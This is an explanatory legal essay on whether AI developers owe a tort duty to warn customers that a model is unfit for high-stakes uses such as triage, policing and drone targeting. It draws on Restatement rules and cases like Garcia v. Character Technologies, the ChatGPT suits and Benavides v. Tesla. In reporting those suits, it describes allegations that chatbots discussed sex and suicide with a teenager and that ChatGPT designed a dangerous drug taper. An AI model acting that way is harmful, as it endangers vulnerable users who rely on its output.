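# Do AI developers owe a legal duty to warn that a model is unfit for high-stakes uses?

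## What is a duty to warn, and what would a warning of unfitness say?

A duty to warn is a supplier's legal obligation to tell users or others about dangers it knows of, or should know of, in what it supplies. In the United States, it is part of tort law, under which people sue for harm that others have wrongly caused them. Most cases concern physical goods such as drugs, machinery and asbestos. The injured person claims that the supplier failed to warn of a danger, and that a warning would have led someone to act differently and prevented the injury.

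AI developers, the companies that train models and supply them to others, now sell to hospitals, police forces and armies. A model is unfit for a job if it cannot do that job reliably enough, given the harm its errors would cause there. The same model may be fit for sorting holiday photographs and unfit for a high-stakes use, one in which an error can cause someone to lose their life, health or liberty. Military targeting, surveillance and clinical care are the high-stakes uses that matter most here.

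Judges made almost none of this law with AI in mind. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two drafters of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, said when that project began in 2024 that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" to sum up. The institute was still holding meetings on a draft in June 2026. Anyone asking what a developer must disclose therefore has to reason by analogy, often from cases about products such as lead paint and ships' pumps.

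### An invented example

Suppose a developer advertises that its model, which reads images and text together, is right 94% of the time, and the developer's own tests support that figure. But only one test image in twenty was dark. The model was right on 70% of the dark images and about 95% of the others, so the dark images lowered the overall figure by little more than a point. For a customer with six dark images in every ten, the model would be right about 80% of the time, which means about 20 errors per 100 images instead of the 6 implied by the advertised figure.

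The developer has the dark-image result in an internal file. It also has a weaker sign of trouble from an engineer's one-off test on 200 pictures of people from populations that were scarce in the training data. The model got 148 right (74%), and nobody followed up.

Three customers end up with the model. All of them have seen the 94% figure and none has seen the internal file.

| Customer | Use of the model | What the customer knows | What the developer knows about the use |
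|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A triage tool, bought from another company, ranks patients by urgency from photographs and notes | Who its patients are, and that night staff take photographs in dim rooms | That the tool is for triage |
| Police force | A search tool, also bought from another company, proposes names for faces in street footage | Where its cameras are and how much of the footage comes from after dark | That the tool is for identifying suspects |
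| Army | Its own engineers build the model into a system that labels people and vehicles in drone footage | Where and when the drones will fly, which it keeps secret; it also has staff who could run tests | Only that the contract covers "image analysis" |

A warning of unfitness combines the developer's knowledge of how the model fails with the customers' knowledge of the conditions in which it will have to work. It would tell the police force that in dim light the model is wrong about 30 images in every 100, that it also did badly in a small trial on unfamiliar populations, and that it is therefore unfit to name suspects from night footage. Saying only that the model "can make mistakes" would not be enough, since that is true of every model in every use.

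### The parts of a claim

Suppose the hospital's tool ranks a patient as not urgent based on a dim photograph of an infected leg wound, and the patient loses the leg and sues the developer. The most common kind of tort claim is negligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove.

- **Duty.** The developer owed this patient some obligation of care.
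- **Breach.** It fell short of that obligation, here by keeping the dark-image result to itself.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to count. Defendants usually answer only for harm that they could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Damage.** The patient suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify; courts have been less willing to compensate lost money alone.

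The claim fails if any one part is missing. If the hospital would have ignored the warning, for instance, the developer's silence did not cause the harm.

Negligence requires proof that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the plaintiff instead has to show that a commercial seller sold a product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified strict liability partly on the ground that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. Whether a model counts as a product is disputed, so plaintiffs have pleaded both theories. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, their estates sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. The suits allege failure to warn and defective design, and Courthouse News reports that they plead each claim in both strict liability and negligence.

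### Two rules from the Restatements

Tort law differs from state to state, so lawyers often start from a Restatement. This is a book in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes court decisions as numbered rules that look like a statute. No legislature enacts it. Courts follow it anyway, because its rules are drawn from their own decisions and because, as a Brooklyn Law School research guide explains, the institute is prestigious and drafts with great care, taking between 9 and 21 years over a text. *Relying on Restatements*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, counts nearly 10,000 citations by American courts and argues that judges too often parse the rules as if a legislature had passed them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2015 that the modern Restatements were "of questionable value", and a Texas statute, discussed in *What is Persuasive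 Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (2020), provides that Restatements are "not controlling" in that state's courts. A Restatement rule is law in a state only so far as that state has adopted it.

Two of the rules matter most here. The older is § 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which a footnote to the Fourth Circuit's *O'Neal v. Celanese Corporation* (1993) reprints in full. It covers anyone who supplies a "chattel", a movable thing, for another person to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm from the intended use if three conditions all hold:

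1. it knows, or has reason to know, that the thing is or is likely to be dangerous for the use for which it supplies it;
2. it has no reason to believe that the people who are to use the thing will realise the danger;
3. it fails to take reasonable care to tell them of the danger, or of the facts that make danger likely.

Setting aside whether a model is a chattel, the police force's case against the developer looks strong on all three conditions. The developer has the dark-image file, the force has seen only the 94% figure, and the developer has kept quiet. It is less clear whether the trial on 200 pictures amounts to "reason to know". The army's case is weaker because its engineers could have found the problem themselves, which bears on the second condition, and because a developer that has heard only of "image analysis" can argue that it never supplied the model for targeting.

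Section 388 is also limited to physical harm. A man whom the police wrongly arrest because of the model's output may lose his liberty without being physically injured, and the section as written does not clearly help him.

The newer rule is § 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998. That volume replaced § 402A of the Second Restatement, a strict-liability rule. The vast majority of states had adopted § 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. Under § 2(c), as set out in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a product is defective when "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and the product is "not reasonably safe" without them.

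A court applying § 388 examines what the supplier knew, what it could assume about its customers, and how carefully it behaved. Under § 2(c), the court examines the product and the warning that should have come with it. The two tests are similar in practice, since a judge can hardly decide which risks were "foreseeable" and which warnings "reasonable" without asking what a careful seller would have done. They differ in who can be liable for a missing warning. Section 2(c) covers warnings that either the seller or a "predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" should have given. The company that sold the hospital its triage tool could therefore be liable for a product that is defective because the developer gave no warning, even if that company never saw the internal file.

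### From the developer to the person harmed

That company is an integrator, which means it builds the model into a finished system for a particular use. The hospital is a deployer, which means it puts the finished system to use. A nurse there reads the tool's ranking and acts on it, and the patient bears the consequences. The police force's chain has the same links, but the army's is shorter because the army does its own integration.

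In *O'Neal*, a worker sued a company with which he had no contract. Celanese, a fibre manufacturer, had sold the contents of a closed factory to a salvage firm. Raymond O'Neal, who worked for the salvage firm, cut up the machines with a torch and said the burning paint gave him lead poisoning. He lost, largely because the salvage firm was experienced enough to recognise the hazard. But the Fourth Circuit quoted with approval a Maryland decision under which the duty to warn ordinarily extends to people who can be expected to use a product or come into harmful contact with it.

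The duty can protect people other than those who must be warned. Section 388 protects users and anyone likely to be "endangered by its probable use", but the warning goes to those for whose use the supplier provides the thing. This suits the AI cases well, because many of the people at risk cannot usefully be warned. The developer can write to the integrator and the army. The integrator can show the nurse an on-screen notice when a photograph is too dark, and the hospital can train its staff and talk to its patients. But nobody can usefully warn a passer-by whose face a street camera picks up, or a family living next to a building that the army's system has labelled. Suzanne Adams was in the same position. According to the suit over her death, Fortune (2025) reported, she never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son. A warning helps such people only if someone further up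 the supply chain receives it and acts differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court's closest guidance on who in a supply chain must warn is *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had delivered pumps, blowers and turbines to the Navy, often without the asbestos that the equipment needed to work. The Navy added it later, and two veterans developed cancer. The Court started from § 388 as the general rule for manufacturers. It refused to make them warn about every part that someone might foreseeably add, because that would be costly and would give users too many warnings. But it did require a warning where the equipment needed the dangerous part, the maker knew or had reason to know that the combination was likely to be dangerous, and the maker had no reason to think that users would realise it. The holding applies only to maritime cases.

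The Supreme Court's reasoning about knowledge applies to AI developers better than its holding does. The Court said that the maker of a finished product will often be better placed to warn than the maker of a part, who may know only that the part could go into any number of products. A developer of a general-purpose model will argue that it is like the maker of a part, and that the integrator should warn. This is a good argument for a developer that sells access to thousands of businesses and doesn't know what they build, but a much weaker one for the developer in the example, which knew that the police tool was for identifying suspects and was alone in knowing about the dark images. The Court also left open the possibility that a parts maker may sometimes have a duty to warn.

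### What a warning of unfitness is not

Plaintiffs often claim a **design defect** along with a missing warning, but one claim can succeed without the other. A design is defective under § 2(b) if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The patient therefore has a design claim if the developer could cheaply have trained the model on more dark images, but not if nobody yet knows how to build a model that reads dim photographs well. In that case the warning claim can still succeed, because a supplier may have to disclose a product's unavoidable risks.

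A warning also differs from a **promise in a contract**. If the developer had guaranteed 94% accuracy in the hospital's own wards, the hospital might sue for breach of warranty. The developer in the example promised only a test result, and the result was accurate, so it kept its promise but may still have failed to warn. The patient, who signed nothing, is relying on a duty that exists whatever the contract says.

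**Bans on certain uses** are unclear as warnings of unfitness. Many developers publish a usage policy, contract terms that say what customers may not do with a model. A developer might forbid using the model to identify suspects because the model is bad at it or because the developer doesn't want the publicity, and a police force reading the ban cannot tell which. If an army's contract has an "any lawful use" clause, the government may use the model for every legal purpose whatever the usage policy says, but the clause gives the army no information about how well the model performs, such as at night.

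Newspaper readers are most likely to confuse the duty to warn of unfitness with the **duty to alert people to a dangerous user**, which comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A psychiatric patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or ought to recognise, that a patient is a serious threat to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose such a duty and 17 that permit therapists to warn but don't require it.

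Several suits would extend this duty to AI companies. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account the previous June and, after some debate, had decided not to tell the authorities. Victims and their families sued in California, alleging that this was negligent. OpenAI replied that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It also denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company made a similar argument in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University.

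However the courts rule on that duty, they will settle little about warnings of unfitness. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have told the police what it learned about a person from her conversations, whereas a patient suing over the triage tool says that the developer should have told the customer what it learned about its model from its own tests. The same facts can give rise to both complaints. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father's suit over his son's suicide, the complaint alleges that Google failed to warn about its Gemini chatbot, and also that the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks without Google restricting it. Lior sees an advantage in arguing that the company should have stepped in, because a court can decide that question without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product. A plaintiff who relies on § 388 or § 2(c) lacks that advantage, since § 388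 covers chattels and § 2(c) covers products.

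## Does failure-to-warn law apply to AI models?

A developer can make three arguments to get a failure-to-warn claim dismissed early. It can argue that a model is a service or a body of information, not a product. It can argue that the model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Or it can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields websites from suits over what their users post. If any of these arguments defeats the whole claim, the contents of the developer's internal file no longer matter.

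Nearly all the rulings so far concern consumer chatbots and social media apps, and most were made on motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim, so a plaintiff who survives the motion still has to prove those facts.

### Product, service or information

Strict liability applies only to products. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and adds that other things, such as electricity, count when they are distributed and used enough like tangible property. A model isn't tangible, and it looks like a service because customers usually reach it over the internet and pay by the month or by use, and the developer keeps changing it. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings,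 according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would settle the question by defining AI systems as products.

Lawyers often add that courts have traditionally treated software as a service, but some of the authority for this is weak. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, cites a 1984 California decision about whether the state could tax programs that a company delivered on punch cards. That ruling concerned what a customer was paying for, so it is weak evidence of who should bear the cost of an injury.

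The stronger objection is that a model supplies information, and courts do not usually hold publishers strictly liable for incorrect information. Three decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show the limits of that protection.

*Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from the crash of an airliner approaching Las Vegas. The crew had a chart from Jeppesen, which turns the government's landing procedures into diagrams. Every figure on the chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, were the same size even though the first covered fifteen miles and the second three. A pilot glancing between them could easily misread the distances. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product, because its purpose was to let a pilot take in the data at a glance.

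*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) arose from a cargo plane's crash into a mountain in Alaska. The alleged fault lay in a government procedure that Jeppesen had turned into a chart. Jeppesen was still strictly liable because it had mass-produced the chart and could have detected the error and asked the government to correct it. If a court accepted that an AI model was a product, the same reasoning would prevent a developer from avoiding liability by blaming its training data for the model's failures.

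The two plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, partly because strict liability might deter authors from publishing. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also said in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result for which it was designed.

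A chatbot that answers questions about mushrooms closely resembles the encyclopedia. The hospital's triage tool is more like the chart because it turns a photograph and notes into a ranking, which the nurse acts on without weighing anyone's ideas. Under these cases, the triage tool's model is easier to classify as a product than the chatbots that plaintiffs are now suing over.

Judges have since applied the distinction to apps, and they have taken different approaches. Some ask what the software as a whole is for. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California court held that Facebook, which connects people, is "more akin to a service than a product", though it did not consider whether the recommendation algorithm might be a product. Others ask where the harm came from. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's ride-hailing app had distracted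 the driver. A Florida judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea it conveyed.

In its 2023 *Order granting and denying in part*, a federal court in California considered hundreds of claims about young people's addiction to social media. The court rejected both sides' "all or nothing approach", as DLA Piper (2024) explains, and tested each claim against each feature of the software. It asked whether the feature resembled a tangible thing or an idea. This method helps a plaintiff who can point to one measurable failing, such as a model's poor reading of dark images. Under the approach in *Jacobs*, however, a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model has a fair chance of persuading the court that it provides a service rather than a product.

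### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character A.I., an app from Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including failure to warn (*Order*, 2025).

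Judge Anne Conway held that Character A.I. was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to what the chatbots had told her son about sex and suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design. That test is generous to plaintiffs, who can trace almost any harmful output back to some design choice.

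The defendants also denied that they owed Sewell a duty of care. The judge agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for comparing them to a hospital with a patient in its custody. But in Florida a duty also arises when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they are in a position to control. Garcia repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the risk. For example, she alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its safety policies, after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into the text. The judge concluded that releasing Character A.I. to the public despite this alleged knowledge was enough to create a duty.

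The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son Sewell's devices. The judge knew of no authority requiring that allegation, and found it enough at this stage that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app had she known of its dangers. Garcia was not the user, so the court accepted a claim that the warning should have reached someone who could have protected the person at risk.

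The court also let the claims against Google proceed, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model. This part of the ruling comes closest to the situation of a developer whose model is used in another company's product.

*Garcia* does not bind other courts. The judge refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as extending the design-focused analysis of the social media cases to standalone AI systems. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

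### Negligence without a product

A negligence claim can proceed even if a court decides that the technology is not a product. In October 2023, the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled against the plaintiffs on strict liability in *Social Media Cases* (2023) because social media platforms were not products. But the judge found that the plaintiffs had properly pleaded negligence (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). In March 2026, a jury in that litigation found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube were negligent in how they designed and operated their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm.

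A plaintiff who has to rely on negligence must show that each defendant was itself careless, so she may lose her claim against an integrator that never saw the internal file. But a negligence claim does not fail just because § 388 covers only "chattels", since a general duty like the one in *Garcia* depends on foreseeable risk and control, whatever the defendant supplied.

Negligence claims over information can still fail, as they did in *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit held that Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, had no duty to check it. The court also refused to require a warning that the book might be incomplete, because Putnam could not have known what to warn about without checking the book, which it had no duty to do. The developer in the invented example cannot use this defence, because it had already done the checking and had the result on file.

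### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was "pure speech", like the dialogue of video game characters, and that users had a First Amendment right to receive it. If so, making the company pay damages for that output would punish protected expression.

The Middle District of Florida accepted half of this argument. The company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualified. She drew on a 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

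The judge left the question open, and another court could well answer it differently. Readers can get ideas from a text whether a person or a machine produced it, and a right to receive information does not obviously depend on the author's state of mind. A company that argued this carefully might succeed, even though Character Technologies did not.

Even then, the argument would barely help a developer against a claim about a missing warning. The patient in the triage example says the developer should have added a fact of its own, not that the court should punish the model's output. Her claim raises a different First Amendment problem, since a duty to warn compels the developer to speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices required by California, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings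 or purely factual disclosures about commercial products. A developer would have more room to object to "unfit to name suspects", which is partly a judgement, than to "wrong on 30 dark images in 100", which is purely factual.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. A model that composes a new answer has surely helped create it, though a developer can argue that the model merely recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies probably cannot use Section 230 as a shield, because it covers what users post and not what the platform itself creates. Section 230 was not one of the defendants'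 main arguments in *Garcia*.

Social media companies have a much better claim to this protection because their users write the posts, but even they have had mixed results. In the federal litigation, they argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the entire complaint, but the court dismissed only part of it. A California judge rejected the Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial, as Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.

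Section 230 is particularly hard to apply to failure-to-warn claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for models knew that two men were using it to find and rape women, and had said nothing. The Ninth Circuit let her sue because she was asking the site only to pass on what it knew, not to remove or edit anyone's post. Meta has disputed how far this reasoning goes, and Gupta Wessler (2025), a law firm for the plaintiffs in the federal social media litigation, replied that the company had not shown that Section 230 limits their failure-to-warn theory. An AI developer's position is weaker than Meta's because its test results are its own information and users had no part in producing them.

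### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of AI suits should eventually produce rulings on all these questions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, in both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI responded that November that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

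More suits followed. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026 under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) put the number at 33 by December 1. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, and a case title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into the coordination when they see it as a sign that courts are willing to embrace the plaintiffs' product liability arguments.

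The other reported rulings are also preliminary. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide while a state court heard the one over his mother's killing. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). One reason, directly relevant to warnings, was that the claims depend on which risks OpenAI knew of, and the known risk of a user harming himself may differ from that of him harming someone else.

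That same month a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) pleads failure to warn in strict liability and negligence. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was an emergency protective measure and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

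Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so those cases depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on what it left out. Press and law-firm accounts show no court ruling by early December 2026 on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech, or whether OpenAI should have warned its users of anything.

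### From chatbots to hospitals, police forces and armies

All these suits, including the medical ones, concern consumer software that people, many of them teenagers, used on their own. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that bad advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. As Law360 describes the two cases, no hospital bought the tool and no clinician read its output.

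The case closest to a high-stakes institutional use went against the plaintiff. New Jersey courts used a risk score from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Days after a court released one defendant, he killed Christian Rodgers, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the score was not a product because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because information and guidance were not tangible enough to qualify.

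A developer that charges for its model cannot use the first of those reasons. The second would apply to the police tool and the triage tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's chart cases, since a chart also turns data into guidance. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but it shows that a plaintiff can lose because a court decides the software is not a product, even when the software is a technical instrument and the stakes are extremely high.

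How the developer sells the model matters too. The notes to § 19 suggest borrowing contract law's distinction between mass-marketed software, which is a good, and software written for one customer, which is a service. The hospital and the police force bought ready-made tools. The army's system is one of a kind, so a developer that adapted its model for that contract would have a strong argument that it provided a service.

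Someone who never used a product may still have a claim if it injures them. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, noting that every other state to face the question had done the same. The chatbot suits over third-party harm are difficult because a user chose to attack someone. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. The developer of the police tool cannot make that argument. An officer who stops the wrong man because the tool suggested his name is using it for the purpose the developer knew about.

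Control is harder for these plaintiffs to show. Character Technologies ran its own app and could have changed it quickly. The developer in the example doesn't decide how the hospital lights its wards or where the army flies its drones, so it can argue that it couldn't control the risk. But part of the risk came from the customers not knowing about the dark images, which the developer could have fixed by sending them the file.

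## What must a developer know, and what must it say?

A developer has to warn only about dangers that it knew of, or should have known of, when it supplied the model, including dangers from misuse that it could foresee. Judges developed that rule for products like ladders and cleaning fluids, which people use in only a few ways. The rule is harder to apply to a model that accepts any image and any question.

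### What counts as knowing

Under § 388, a company has "reason to know" of a danger if it has information from which a reasonable person would infer that the danger exists. This standard doesn't require the company to investigate. In the invented example, the model scored 74% in the engineer's trial on 200 pictures of people from unfamiliar populations. Given the small sample, the true figure is probably between 68% and 80%, well below the advertised 94%. The developer therefore has reason to know that something is wrong, even if it can't yet tell whether the cause is the people's appearance or something else about the pictures, such as poor lighting. A developer that had never run the trial would lack this information, and § 388 as written might not apply to it.

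The Restatement (Third) is more demanding, because an official comment to § 2 treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test what they sold. But under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), even a strict-liability plaintiff in California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, must show that the danger was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the defendant distributed the product. A developer there would not have to warn about a failure that no test could have found at the time.

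Poor reading of dark photographs is nowhere near that limit, since anyone can sort test images by brightness. It is harder to say how many other conditions a reasonable developer would have checked. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely by common practice. It argues that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may therefore carry legal weight. If a court agreed, a developer couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't test on dark photographs either.

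### A product with endless uses

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls general-purpose models "polymathic", and one developer's customers may include a bakery, a bank and a navy. If everything a model could do counts as foreseeable, the developer has to warn about everything, and its customers will stop reading the warnings. The Supreme Court worried about such over-warning in *DeVries*. But a developer can escape the duty by having no particular use in mind if only intended uses count.

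A court could limit the duty to uses for which the developer markets its model. A company that advertises its model for hospital triage can expect hospitals to use it for triage. This test is easy to apply, but it leaves out customers who never saw an advertisement, and it would encourage developers to describe their models as vaguely as possible.

A developer can learn more about how its model will be used from its contracts. It knew what the triage tool and the police tool were for, so it could foresee both uses whether or not it had advertised them. It knew only that the army wanted "image analysis". If the contract allowed "any lawful use", the developer would struggle to call targeting unforeseeable, since it would have agreed in advance to every legal purpose. But it still wouldn't know from that clause which dangers the army most needed to hear about.

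A developer may also learn about uses from its own data. If thousands of requests a day contain faces from street cameras at night, the developer has reason to know what someone is doing with the model. But some customers run models on their own servers or forbid the developer to keep their data. A test based only on what the developer has seen would also give it a reason not to look.

Any one of these three kinds of evidence ought to be enough to make a use foreseeable, but no court has adopted that rule for AI, and it still wouldn't cover the army. The more important flaw in the argument from endless uses is that the developer knows the model fails on dark images and can tell every customer so without guessing what any of them will do. A sensible duty would require the developer to give every customer error rates by condition. If it has marketed, contracted for or seen a customer's use,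 it would also have to say plainly when the model is unfit for that use. The army would then get the error rate for dark images, and the police force would get that figure and a warning not to use the model to name suspects from night footage.

The danger of some failures does depend on the use. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with people may be harmless in a cooking app and dangerous for someone with delusions, and no table of conditions would show that. For such failures, the developer's liability would depend on what it knew, or should have known, about who was using the model and why.

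### Warnings against marketing: *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most useful test so far of a software warning comes from a car crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. He dropped his phone, bent to find it and ran through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but had not alerted McGee to any of them.

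Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, because every driver knows how dangerous it is not to watch the road. In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the question was instead whether people would find it obvious that they couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's marketing suggested otherwise. The name "Autopilot" was arguably confusing, and in Tesla's own surveys a significant number of consumers thought it meant that the car could drive itself. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but Bloom held that this made no difference on this point, because the legal test is what would be obvious to a reasonable person.

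McGee admitted that he was responsible for the car. He also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom thought a jury could conclude from this testimony that McGee knew his duties as a driver but not how often the system might fail to brake.

Bloom then looked at the messages on the car's screen, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under Florida law, a warning should mention the significant dangers of misusing the product, such as serious injury or death. The messages didn't, so she treated them as instructions instead of warnings.

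The owner's manual mentioned death several times, and Bloom found that its warnings appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was inadequate, but a warning can also be inadequate because of where the seller puts it. The plaintiffs' expert testified that drivers had trouble getting to the manual through the car's touchscreen. Florida courts weigh how dangerous the product is, the form in which people use it, the form and intensity of the warnings, the burden of giving them, and the chance that they will reach the people who need them. Bloom left that judgment to a jury.

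Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could still turn Autopilot on along two-lane county roads like the one where McGee crashed. In the three months he had owned the car, Tesla's system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury faulted both the car's design and its warnings, so nobody can tell how much of the 33% was for the warnings.

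Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. It said that McGee had received one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash, and that nobody needs "an additional warning to follow its warnings". It also argued that statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, were irrelevant because McGee had neither heard nor read them. Bloom refused, holding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

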